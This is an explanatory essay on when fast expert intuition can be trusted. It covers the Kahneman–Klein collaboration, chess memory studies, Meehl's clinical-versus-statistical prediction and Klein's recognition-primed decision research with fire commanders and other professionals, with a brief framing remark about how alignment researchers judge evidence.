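# When fast expert intuition is trustworthy: recognition-primed decisions and environment validity

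## Two traditions of research on expert intuition

Expert intuition is the quick judgment that people with long experience in a field make without deliberate reasoning. An experienced fire commander can sense that a house is dangerous, and a nurse that an infant is falling ill, before either can explain why. Other professionals judge just as quickly but badly. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, lists stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors among the occupations in which experienced people have performed poorly. Both groups can feel equally confident. For decades, one camp of psychologists was mostly interested in the successes of experts and another in their failures.

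The same question applies to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment evidence means the observations (tests, experiments, incidents, measurements of a system's internal workings) from which people judge whether a system pursues those aims. Researchers form quick impressions of this evidence too, so it matters whether their hunches are more like the fire commander's or the stockbroker's.

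### Automatic and deliberate thinking

Both traditions use "intuition" to mean a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that produced it. A cue is an observable feature of a situation that may indicate its hidden state or its outcome. Intuitions are not limited to experts. Most people can hear from a familiar voice on the phone that the speaker is tired, but few could identify the cues they used.

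Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, reserve the word "expert" for people whose knowledge of one particular field, acquired through experience or training, leads to superior performance that they can reproduce. They must be able to reproduce it because anyone can have a good year by luck. Many researchers use a looser definition, and much of the disagreement between the two traditions stems from this difference.

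Psychologists also sort thinking into two kinds. System 1 operations are automatic, involuntary and almost effortless. System 2 operations are controlled and effortful, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or filling in a tax form. Intuitions come from System 1. Checking them requires System 2, and people often skip the check, or do it poorly because another demanding task is taking up their attention.

With practice, fast System 1 judgments can become better than slow System 2 ones, though Larrick and Feiler observe that most research on decision making assumes System 2 gives the better decisions. A teenager learning to drive has to remind herself to check the blind spot before changing lanes, so she is slow and easily distracted. After thousands of hours she checks it without thinking and drives better, relying largely on System 1. (One side effect is that skilled people are often bad at explaining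 what they do, because they no longer notice the separate steps.) The speed of a judgment is therefore a poor guide to its quality, since a beginner and a master may both answer in a second.

### From chess masters to recognition

The tradition that admires expert intuition goes back to research on chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in work first published in 1946, had players think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters came up with the right moves to think about, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

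He did find a difference in memory, and Chase and Simon (1973) repeated that part of his work in *Perception in Chess*. They showed each player a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, for five seconds and then asked the player to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong club player about eight and a beginner about four. When they arranged the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

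Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player takes in as a unit, rather than to a better memory in general. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so somebody who recalls 20 pieces after a glance must be storing them in groups of four or five. The master recognised four of the nine positions in a later set but recalled them hardly better than the rest (83 against 79 per cent of the pieces), so he was not relying on memory of whole games. Chase and Simon estimated that a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 chunks, which take about a decade of serious play to build up.

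This experiment had only one player at each level, though its results agree closely with de Groot's. Later research has also qualified the finding about random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that experts have some advantage in remembering random material from their own field. Recalling a position is also different from choosing a good move in it. It is plausible, but only an inference, that the patterns that let a master take in the board at a glance also bring promising moves to mind.

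Herbert Simon later extended the idea to all intuition. In his 1992 account, a cue in the situation reminds experts of something they have already learned, and what they remember tells them what to do. Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Kahneman and Klein both endorse this definition because it explains intuition without magic. A nurse who sees that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog, and neither can list the cues. The definition also limits intuition to patterns that exist in the world and that the person has had a chance to learn.

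In the 1980s Klein and his colleagues took the approach out of the laboratory and interviewed commanders of firefighting companies. They found that the commanders usually considered a single course of action without comparing it with another. Work like this led to naturalistic decision making, the research tradition that studies how experienced people make decisions in real work settings. Its researchers don't expect experts to explain their own decisions accurately, so they interview them at length about particular incidents and try to work out which cues guided those decisions. They have always studied failures as well as successes, and the movement came together after a disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1989 some 30 researchers who had been studying firefighters,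 officers, nuclear plant controllers and others met to see what they had in common.

### From clinicians to biases

The sceptical tradition began with an argument over whether statistics about groups can predict what an individual will do. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that they cannot. Even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because whether he reoffends depends on his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later replied that if every patient is unique, a doctor's past patients are no help with the next one, and clinical experience is as worthless as statistics.

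Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota, ended up closer to Hill. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts how Meehl turned a 1947 lecture series into a book, struggled to find a publisher, and brought it out in 1954 as *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked whether a specialist or a formula, given the same information, better predicts which of a few possible outcomes will occur, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or an applicant will do well in law school. He gathered about 20 comparisons, and the formula matched or beat the specialist in almost all of them, although Kahneman and Klein point out that in practice the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl still thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and for making and recording the observations that a formula depends on.

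Kahneman read the book in 1955, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, and it explained something that had been bothering him. His job included interviewing candidates for officer training and predicting how they would do. He left each interview feeling strongly that he knew the person, but the officer school's results showed that the predictions were nearly worthless. He was most struck that he still felt he knew the next candidate just as well.

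In 1969, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the first study in what became the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies systematic errors in intuitive judgment. They asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments would need. Relying on intuition, the experts gave bad answers to questions whose answers they knew how to compute.

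In this tradition, a heuristic is a mental shortcut that often works by answering an easier question than the one asked. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a university student about to graduate, who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, people immediately think of a number about as impressive as reading at four. They have answered the easier question of how remarkable it is to read at that age. Early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's grades.

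The two camps mostly studied different kinds of intuition. Klein's colleagues studied intuitions that develop through long experience with a particular task, while Kahneman's studied those people have when they lack such experience or have plenty of it but learned little from it. The findings don't contradict each other, but both kinds of intuition come to mind in the same way, and the person having one can't tell which kind it is.

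### Two tests of an expert

The two traditions also disagreed about who counts as an expert. Researchers in naturalistic decision making mostly rely on the judgment of colleagues and take the best practitioners as the standard. If firefighters say that a fire would have spread less with captain X there instead of captain Y, then X counts as an expert, provided that their agreement reflects real results. Researchers on heuristics and biases set a much higher standard, asking whether the professional predicts as well as a statistical model that makes the best use of the same information.

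Recht shows why the statistical test is so hard to pass. Sort the cases into groups with identical data. Within one group, let *q* be the share of people to whom the event happens (they reoffend, say). Let *p* be the forecast, and S(*p*, *y*) the penalty for forecasting *p* when the outcome is *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty in the group is then

*q* · S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · S(*p*, 0)

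No term in this expression refers to a particular person. Once the scoring rule is fixed, the best forecast depends only on *q*. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome (the Brier score), the best forecast is *p* = *q*.

For example, suppose that 30 of 100 parolees with the same record reoffend. A formula that gives all of them a risk of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21. A psychiatrist gives half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.5, for reasons unrelated to who will reoffend. His forecasts also average 0.3, but his average penalty is 0.25. Treating like cases differently raises his penalty, unless he has noticed something that the data leave out.

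A clinician may notice something that a formula misses. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has a broken leg this Friday. The formula gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go, while anyone who knows about the leg would put it at zero. Meehl granted that clinicians might be good at spotting such exceptions. He proposed checking how often they are right when they declare a case exceptional, and ignoring those judgements if the formula still does better.

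Recht concludes that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition" once everybody agrees to score by averages. But the algebra shows only that the best possible rule beats anyone confined to the same data. A rule built from old records may fall well short of the best one for reasons Recht himself lists, such as missing data, uninformative features, or a population that has changed since the records were made. Researchers had to compare real formulas with real clinicians to learn that the formulas win so often.

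The same person can pass one test of expertise and fail the other. The best diagnostician in a psychiatric clinic might be clearly better than the trainees and get her colleagues' hard cases, yet predict less accurately than a formula with a handful of variables. One researcher would call her an expert and another would count her as an example of failed expert judgment, and both would have their facts right. For a fire captain, the statistical test may not be possible, because a formula needs a measurable outcome and many similar cases, and both are hard to get from building fires.

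The reputation test also has a weakness, because peers can identify skill only in a field where they see who succeeds. Larrick and Feiler imagine an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about the stars, but whose predictions have no connection with what happens. A panel of fellow astrologers might still rate him very highly.

### The joint paper of 2009

Kahneman had come to loathe what he called "angry science", the usual way of settling such disputes, in which each side attacks the other's weakest argument and nobody concedes anything. His alternative was adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree commit to working on the question together. In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls thinking it obvious that he and Klein were both right, and says he invited Klein to help find the boundary between the marvels of intuition and its flaws. In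 *Conversations With Kahneman*, Klein dates the start to 2004 and recalls that they first tried to convert each other but soon saw it was hopeless. The paper took them about six years, and colleagues on both sides objected to the project.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart_Armstrong counted four main bodies of research on expertise that largely ignored one another, and he mentioned the joint paper as one of the few exceptions. Besides the two traditions in this section, the four include research on which tasks allow expertise at all and research on how to combine the opinions of several experts.

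The two men agreed that an intuition deserves trust when the person works in an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and has had a real chance to learn them. They also agreed that the person's confidence does not show whether these conditions are met. The paper reports no new experiment, and they acknowledge in it that others had already reached many of the same conclusions. It carries weight mostly because two people with opposite sympathies reviewed the evidence and arrived at the same conditions.

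Kahneman and Klein still had different outlooks after working together. Kahneman pushed for their paper's subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree", which Klein finds "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman also says that in the end "we did not really agree". Klein continued to dislike the word "bias" and distrust formal methods. When an organisation resisted a new algorithm, Kahneman tended to see an obstacle to overcome, and Klein a reason to doubt the algorithm. Klein laughed at rules that lead bureaucrats into stupid mistakes, and Kahneman at smug experts who fail.

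Both thought that most everyday intuitions are sound and that some professional ones are not, but they still had different hunches about how common the exceptions are. The research of the two camps can't easily settle this factual question, because one side looked for people whom their colleagues admired and the other looked for tasks on which people go wrong. A count of successes in either collection would mainly reflect how the researchers had picked their cases.

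## How a recognition-primed decision works

The research on fire commanders began in 1985 with a grant from the US Army, which wanted to know how experienced people decide when they have almost no time and lives depend on the result. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), a guide from Klein's training firm, recounts that the first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein writes that the commander agreed he had options, but it was usually obvious to him what to do.

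Klein and his colleagues eventually took this answer almost literally. They proposed that commanders make recognition-primed decisions (RPD), in which recognising a situation as typical brings a workable action to mind. The commander then checks that action by imagining it being carried out, without comparing it with other options.

### The interviews

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers from seven fire departments. The officers averaged 23 years of firefighting, and none had less than 12. They described 32 incidents that had been unusual or hard to command: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. (Three of the fires were really stages of one week-long blaze at an oil pumping station.)

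Each interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then worked out a timeline with him and went back through it, asking what he could see and hear at each moment, what he was trying to achieve, and what else he had considered doing.

The unit of analysis was the decision point, a moment when the officer could have acted in more than one way. The officers rarely noticed such moments, so the interviewers had to look for them. They asked what options had existed, then what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes they suggested options themselves. They counted a decision point whenever they could find at least two options, and they found 156 decision points, or about five per incident.

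This procedure affects how to read the results, because many of the 156 were decisions only from an observer's point of view. The researchers had started with the ordinary definition of a decision as choosing one option from two or more, and by that definition the chief was right that he didn't make any. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, uses a wider definition that counts any commitment to a course of action where plausible alternatives exist, even if the person doesn't identify them. This is reasonable, since a commander who sends a crew into a building is responsible for not having sent it elsewhere. But counting only the moments when officers felt torn would have yielded far fewer decisions, and a much larger share of them would have involved comparing options.

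The researchers then sorted the decision points by how the officer had chosen, which took three to seven hours per incident. A second member of the team read and criticised each analysis, and the principal investigators went over it again, but they did not formally measure whether two people coding the same interview independently would agree. That omission is a real weakness, because some of the categories overlapped. For example, the team had planned to separate decisions that follow a simple rule from decisions that rest on recognising a type of situation, but could not do so reliably.

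### What the commanders reported

The table shows the final sorting, with the number of decisions in each group that took less than a minute.

| How the officer chose | Decision points | Share | Under a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation as typical | 127 | 81% | 114 |
| Compared two or more options | 18 | 12% | 5 |
| Constructed a new option | 11 | 7% | 3 |
| All | 156 | 100% | 122 |

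Officers compared options in fewer than 12 per cent of cases, even though the researchers had picked incidents for their difficulty. (Klein and colleagues list 18 comparisons in their table but mention 16 in their discussion, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Eight of the 18 comparisons came from the pumping-station fire, which was unlike anything the officers had faced. There they searched for options, usually as a group, and tried to work out the advantages and drawbacks, and five of the eight decisions took more than five minutes. In the other ten comparisons, the officer decided within five minutes, based on one or a few considerations. One officer, who had to get a man into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a hand ladder over the remaining side rails because it was safer. Another, worried about a gas leak in an empty house, looked for someone with a key instead of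 breaking in, because he knew that the public saw firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". In the examples that the researchers give from outside the pumping station, no officer looked for further options or worked through all the pros and cons.

About 78 per cent of all the decisions took less than a minute. These times are rough, since Klein and colleagues recorded an officer's "immediately" as under a minute. The times also cover only the choice of an action. The researchers concede that they did not time how long the officer took to size up the situation, which was often the most important part. A commander who walked round a building for three minutes and then gave an order at once would count as having decided in under a minute.

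The researchers rated time pressure themselves, on a scale from one to four. They put 61 per cent of the decisions at the top two levels, where the commander was about to lose control of the incident or somebody's life was in danger. Officers never compared options in the 39 decisions at the highest level. They also relied on recognition in most of the less urgent cases, so time pressure can't fully explain why they used it.

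Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They had guessed that commanders would save time by comparing only two options, and had thought this a radical hypothesis. They had also expected commanders to reason by analogy with particular past fires. When they asked about this, they found only three cases, none of which involved using one whole fire as a guide to another. In one, a chief noticed a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. The researchers' explanation is that an officer who has been to hundreds of house fires no longer remembers most of them separately, because they have merged into a prototype, a general picture of the usual layout and behaviour of that type of fire and the usual ways to fight it.

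### Whether the officers could know how they decided

All of this evidence comes from what people said about their own thinking, often long afterwards. Thirteen of the 32 incidents were more than a year old, and four were more than five years old. Klein and colleagues reply that, in earlier research with similar interviews, people reported unusual events at work more fully and accurately than routine ones. They add that officers described even old fires in vivid detail, but this is weaker support because vivid memories can be wrong.

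Inaccurate introspection is a harder problem for these interviews than inaccurate memory. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported laboratory experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced their responses. If this is generally true, a commander may sincerely report that he considered one option when he had unconsciously rejected several others. The fireground researchers replied that people sometimes report their thinking incorrectly, but this doesn't mean they always do. Critics of Nisbett and Wilson had pointed out that asking people why they did something invites them to speculate. The fireground interviewers therefore avoided simply asking why, and asked officers to recreate what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment.

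They also tried to make sure officers weren't just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear. They probed first for rules, calculation and comparison of options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when that produced no such account. The officers kept insisting they had not thought about alternatives. This is the most convincing part of the reply, because the interviewers had expected the opposite answer and pushed for it.

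Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, considers whether commanders compare options unconsciously. He admits he cannot show that they don't, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they do, since nobody can prove that something isn't happening. He also thinks it unlikely that people can do an analytical comparison in less than a minute. That is a fair argument against a conscious comparison with weights and scores, but a weaker one against an unconscious comparison, which might be very fast. Interviews can't settle the matter, because they are good evidence that commanders did not knowingly compare options but weaker evidence about what they did instead.

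In the 1988 report, the researchers say that they don't offer their data as firm evidence for the model, and that the interviews let them generate new hypotheses. On the fireground study alone, Collins's position is close to theirs. In *Gary Klein’s Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's 1998 book, he accepts that stories can communicate subtle points of expertise but doubts that they can reliably identify causes and effects.

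### From cues to action

In the model that came out of the interviews, the commander first takes in three kinds of information: the goals he might pursue, what he can see, hear and feel, and the causes at work (what is burning, for example, and where the fire can spread in the building). Together these match a prototype, which gives him expectations about what will happen next and a queue of possible actions, with the most typical first. He evaluates the first action, usually by imagining it, and then carries it out, modifies it, or rejects it and moves to the next.

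In his 1993 version, Klein describes four aspects of recognition: what the commander expects, which actions are typical, which goals he can reasonably achieve, and which cues deserve his attention. Recognition therefore comes from cues but also changes which ones matter.

In one of the incidents, for example, a captain answered a call about a basement fire in a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke from outside, went down to the basement and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He recognised it as a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread, and the cue he needed was how far up the chute it had gone. He expected that his crews could get above it in time. His action was to send hoses to the lower floors, because firefighters attack a fire in a shaft from above.

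The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The captain went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the hallway, and he recognised a different situation, in which the whole building was at risk. He gave up trying to put the fire out, called for more crews and began search and rescue. The front stairway, which had not mattered to him a few minutes earlier, was now the main escape route. His crews got about 20 people out.

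The captain never weighed fighting the fire against evacuating the building. His first understanding of the situation made one action obvious, and when that understanding changed, a different action became obvious. His first understanding was wrong, which the researchers attributed to an incomplete inspection. The model describes how he decided, and would do so equally well if he had never gone back to the front of the building.

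A commander can discover that he has misread a situation when it doesn't develop as he expected. At a fire in a plastics factory, the officer in charge aimed his hoses at what he took to be the source of the smoke. If he had been right, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning somewhere further inside. A commander may also act on a mismatch before he can explain it, as when a captain ordered his crew out of a house that was oddly hot and quiet, shortly before the floor fell in.

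The factory fire also shows why the researchers found no simple rules that a novice could safely use. Firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy, which can mean that fire is weakening it from below. Because all roofs feel spongy to an inexperienced person, the officer went up to feel it himself, then ordered everyone off. Anyone can learn that firefighters should leave a roof that is about to collapse, but learning to recognize one takes walking on a lot of roofs.

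### Three forms of the decision

Klein later distinguished three forms of the recognition-primed decision, which differ in how much work the person does beyond recognising the situation.

The simplest recognition-primed decision is a plain match, in which the commander recognises the situation, knows the usual response and gives the order. At one ordinary house fire, the officer sent a hose in through the house. The interviewers asked why he hadn't sent it round the back and through a window, which might have been quicker. He had never considered it. Water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house, and the aim is to drive it out. He could explain this to the interviewers, but he had not reasoned it through at the time.

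In the second form, the person has to diagnose the situation before any action comes to mind. They may look for more information or try to imagine a story that would explain what they see. Klein gives the example of an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about an off-course Libyan airliner. The pilot had appeared to be about to land and had then fled west. The general tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do this, failed, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. The goal and the action then both seemed obvious, and he had the plane forced down. Klein thinks that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy. But failing to imagine an innocent explanation is good evidence only if the observer would probably have thought of one had it existed, and people can act for reasons an observer would never guess.

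In the third form, the situation is clear, but the person is not sure that the action will work, so he first imagines how it would unfold. This is called mental simulation. During a forest fire, a command team planned to move its crews along a road. A staff member noticed that a slight shift in the wind could bring the fire across it. The others could picture this too, so they closed the road and used a less convenient one, without scoring the two roads against each other.

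Sometimes the simulation is more elaborate. The acting head of a rescue squad found an unconscious driver in a crashed car whose doors had jammed. Other firefighters were shouting for him to follow standard procedure and force the doors open with a hydraulic tool. He saw that the roof posts were nearly severed and thought of removing the roof and lifting the man out. He had heard of people doing this but had never tried it. He imagined the whole sequence at least twice, including how he would turn the man and where he would support his back. He found no problem, so he gave the order.

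The rescue succeeded, but the driver's legs turned out to be wedged under the dashboard, and other firefighters had to free them. Nothing in the account suggests that the officer had pictured this. A mental simulation can include only what the person already knows or thinks to include, so running it again is not an independent check.

The three forms mix fast and slow thinking in different proportions. Klein describes pattern matching as the intuitive part of the model (System 1) and mental simulation as the conscious, analytical part (System 2). He argues that relying on patterns alone would be too risky, because they sometimes lead to a flawed option, and that deliberating about everything would be so slow that the fire would get out of control. The commanders therefore did not always rely on intuition alone, and someone who acts on the first idea in a doubtful case without imagining the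 result is not deciding the way Klein's model describes.

### The overpass rescue

The 1988 report's most detailed example of the third form is a rescue on a winter night in 1985. A woman had fallen from a highway overpass and was lying face down, barely conscious, across the metal bars that held up a road sign above the traffic. A rescue squad's lieutenant arrived, and two of his men climbed out without safety ropes and held her arms and legs just as she began to slide. He now had to find a way to secure her.

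The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which snaps on quickly and lets a crew lift a person. But it fastens from the front, and she was lying face down. The lieutenant imagined his men turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and them. He imagined attaching the harness from behind and thought that it would badly strain her back, so he rejected it. Tests the next day showed that he was right about the strain.

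Next he thought of a Howd strap, but it also attaches from the front and had the same problems, so he rejected it too. His third idea was to use only part of the strap in some unusual way, but he couldn't think of a method simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily from behind and has a single buckle, and his men could tie it to a rope. He pictured this, saw no difficulty and sent for the belt less than a minute after he arrived.

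The belt was too big for the woman, who was slender and wearing a light jacket, because manufacturers size ladder belts for firefighters in heavy protective coats. When she began to slip off the bar, the lieutenant tried to guide her down with the belt, but she slid through it. By then a second crew had raised a ladder from the road below, and she fell into their arms.

There was also a simple solution, tying a rope round her wrists, but the lieutenant thought of it only afterwards. Klein and colleagues note that firefighters no longer regarded rope as a main rescue tool, so it did not come to mind.

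This incident strongly supports the model's account of the process. The lieutenant considered four options one after the other, without comparing any two of them. The first two came to him in the order of standard practice, which is why the researchers speak of a queue of actions. He had to construct the other two. The incident is much weaker evidence of good judgement. By imagining how each option would play out, he correctly rejected three but wrongly accepted the fourth, and his experience kept him from seeing a better one. The woman survived because he had also ordered a truck onto the road below to block the traffic and raise a ladder.

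### One option at a time

Textbooks recommend a very different procedure, called side-by-side evaluation. The decision maker lists the options, chooses and weights the criteria, rates every option on every criterion, and takes the option with the highest total. If the lieutenant had rated four pieces of equipment on five criteria, such as speed and danger to the crew, he would have needed 20 ratings before he had a result to act on.

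In serial evaluation, a person considers one option at a time and moves on to another only after rejecting it. They always have a current best idea and can act on it if time runs out. Klein and colleagues regarded this as the main advantage for a fire commander, who may have to act at any moment.

Other psychologists had already proposed shortcuts that reduce the work of a full comparison, and the researchers checked whether any of them fitted what the commanders did. In "elimination by aspects", which Tversky described in 1972, a person starts with several options, strikes out those that fail the first criterion, then those that fail the second, and stops when one is left. But the commanders did not start with several options, and the remaining option might still be unacceptable on a criterion the person never reached. A closer match was a method of taking one option at a time and rejecting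 it if it falls below a minimum standard on any criterion. However, the commanders judged an action by imagining carrying it out and watching for trouble, and didn't seem to go through a list of standards.

The commanders considered options one at a time and stopped at the first that seemed good enough. Herbert Simon had named this "satisficing" in the 1950s, as opposed to optimising, which means looking for the best option. He was objecting to economists' portrayal of people as always finding the best choice, because finding it usually takes more time and information than anyone has.

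Klein and colleagues pointed out that if a person satisfices by trying options in a random order, the first workable one may take a long time to turn up. Suppose each option a person thinks of has a chance *p* of being workable, independently of the others. He then has to examine an average of 1/*p* options to find a workable one. An expert whose ideas work four times out of five examines 1.25 options on average, while a beginner whose ideas work one time in five examines five. Satisficing is therefore fast only for people who think of good options early. The RPD model adds the claim that experience leads people to do so, and *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website calls this the model's "most critical assertion". The fireground interviews could not test this claim, because the researchers were studying how officers decided and did not set out to score whether the decisions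 were correct.

The method can also miss better options, because the person stops at the first workable one. Klein thinks this often matters little, because the closer two options are in merit, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. That is true when both options really are workable, but the overpass rescue shows a more serious danger. If an error in the simulation makes a bad option seem workable, the person accepts it and stops looking for a good one.

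### How common it is

The first study's figure of about 80 per cent is the best-known number about recognition-primed decisions, but later studies by the same group found lower ones. Klein collected the figures in 1993, and the table shows the share of decision points at which people relied on recognition.

| People studied | Decision points | Share by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
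| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Forest fire command teams | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted. By Klein's account, the first study included every decision point, even trivial ones, while the second included only non-routine command decisions. He also says coders classed a decision as analytical if they found any sign that the person had even briefly contrasted two options. That rule would tend to understate the share of recognition-based decisions. The later coding was also better checked, with coders agreeing in 87 to 94 per cent of cases in a separate test.

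In 2008 Klein wrote that the share of decisions made by recognition "generally ranged from 80% to 90%", but only the first study in his 1993 table reaches that range. A more careful summary is that experienced people make roughly half of their difficult decisions by recognition, and a larger share when easy decisions are included.

The evidence from comparing experts with novices is also weaker than it first appears. Klein recalls that before the fireground study he and his colleagues believed that novices jump at the first idea while experts deliberate, but they found that experts could come up with a single course of action while novices needed to compare options. In the second study, experts relied on recognition at 58 per cent of decision points and novices at 46 per cent, but with only 81 decision points in total, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Since even novices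 relied on recognition almost half the time, having one option come to mind and feeling no need for another is not by itself a mark of expertise.

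## How good fast expert decisions are in the field and in timed chess

Experts can decide by recognition and still decide badly. The interviews with fire commanders explained how the officers chose but did not establish how good their choices were. Later studies of naval officers, anaesthetists and British fire commanders also found that experienced people seldom compare options, but these studies did not score the decisions either. The best evidence on quality comes from chess, where players choose under time limits and a computer can rate their moves.

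### Recognition on warships and in operating theatres

The USS Vincennes was an Aegis cruiser, which Kahneman and Klein describe as one of the most technologically advanced systems the US Navy had. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied the officers who defend these cruisers against air attack. They wanted to identify which decisions the officers make, how they make them and which cues they need, to help the Navy design better training and displays.

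In a 1996 study, Kaempf, Klein and two colleagues examined actual air-defence incidents on Aegis cruisers. Klein (1997) reports in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* that the commanding officers and tactical action officers relied mainly on recognition and compared options less than 5 per cent of the time. The fire commanders compared options more often, at about 12 per cent of their decision points.

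Anaesthetists face similar pressure when they struggle to get a breathing tube into an unconscious patient, who may run out of oxygen within minutes. Schnittker, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Decision Pathways in Challenging Airway Management Episodes*, asked experienced practitioners to describe one such episode, using an interview method that grew out of the fireground research. In the vast majority of decisions, a familiar cue led directly to an action. In a few, the anaesthetist compared options, but only after recognising the kind of situation. Marsden, Kellett and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, report that 91 per cent of the decisions in that study were recognition-primed.

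Other researchers have watched people at work in simulations, which avoids relying on their memories. Klein mentions studies of airline crews dealing with malfunctions in a flight simulator, British Army officers on exercises, and Navy electronic warfare technicians. People in these studies did not often compare options. He says 50 to 95 per cent of experienced people's decisions fit the recognition model, although his 1993 table included a group of tank platoon leaders at 42 per cent. Even so, the general finding has held up in many occupations.

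However, experts who decide mostly by recognition can still make very different decisions. Marsden and colleagues interviewed ten air-ambulance doctors in the south of England about when they give blood to injured patients at the scene. All ten had at least five years' experience as consultants in this work and taught or published on it. They made recognition-primed decisions and agreed that a patient whose circulation is about to fail needs blood at once, but they disagreed about less extreme cases. One gave blood more readily than colleagues did, so that patients would reach hospital in a better state. Another said they would not give blood to a patient who had stopped bleeding and was not in an awful state.

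For some patients, these two doctors would recognise the same injuries but do opposite things, so at least one would be making the worse choice. Neither could easily find out which, because air-ambulance doctors often don't learn what happened to their patients. "Are we actually getting it right or not? I'd love to know," one of the ten told the interviewer.

### Fire commanders on film

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, fitted small head-mounted cameras to 23 incident commanders from six UK fire services and recorded 33 real incidents. The commanders had spent an average of almost 14 years in command positions, though two had spent less than five. Two of the researchers, both experienced fire officers, stayed with the crews for six days and nights at each service so they could go along when a call came in.

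UK guidance at the time described a commander as assessing the situation, then forming a plan, then carrying it out. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues coded what each commander did as one of these three activities and removed immediate repetitions, so that "assess, assess, act, act, plan, assess, act" became "assess, act, plan, assess, act". They then calculated how often assessment led to a plan and how often it led straight to action. In this example it leads to action both times, so the commander never followed the sequence in the guidance. When both coders scored the same three excerpts, their sequences agreed more than 95 per cent of the time. Each commander also watched the film within a day of the incident and explained what he or she had been thinking, which gave the researchers a check on the coding.

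The commanders usually went straight from assessing the situation to acting, even when they had time to plan. In one such incident, a car had rolled over several times and hit a lamppost, but the trapped driver was not seriously hurt and the paramedics saw no need to hurry. The pattern was similar across levels of risk and urgency, which agrees with Klein's finding that time pressure alone can't explain why commanders rely on recognition.

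The films give less support to the other half of the recognition-primed decision model, mental simulation. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues saw little evidence that commanders thought ahead about the consequences of their actions. Most of the actions may have been too routine to need checking, or the commanders may have checked them silently. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey accept that commanders may plan without showing it. Film is a better record than memory of what a commander did and said, but neither film nor interviews reliably reveal options that the commander considered for a second and dropped.

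### Three questions before acting

When a commander plans silently, the crew doesn't know the plan and can't follow it. A cue can also set off an action that is wrong for the incident as a whole. In Cohen-Hatton and Honey's example, a commander learns that people are trapped in a burning building and immediately sends in a rescue crew. But if the smoke shows that a backdraft (an explosion that occurs when fresh air reaches hot, unburnt gases) is imminent, the commander has to do something else first.

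They therefore taught commanders to ask three quick questions once an action had come to mind: why they were doing it, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. Commanders still come up with the action through recognition, but the questions add a short, deliberate check, much like the simulation in Klein's model.

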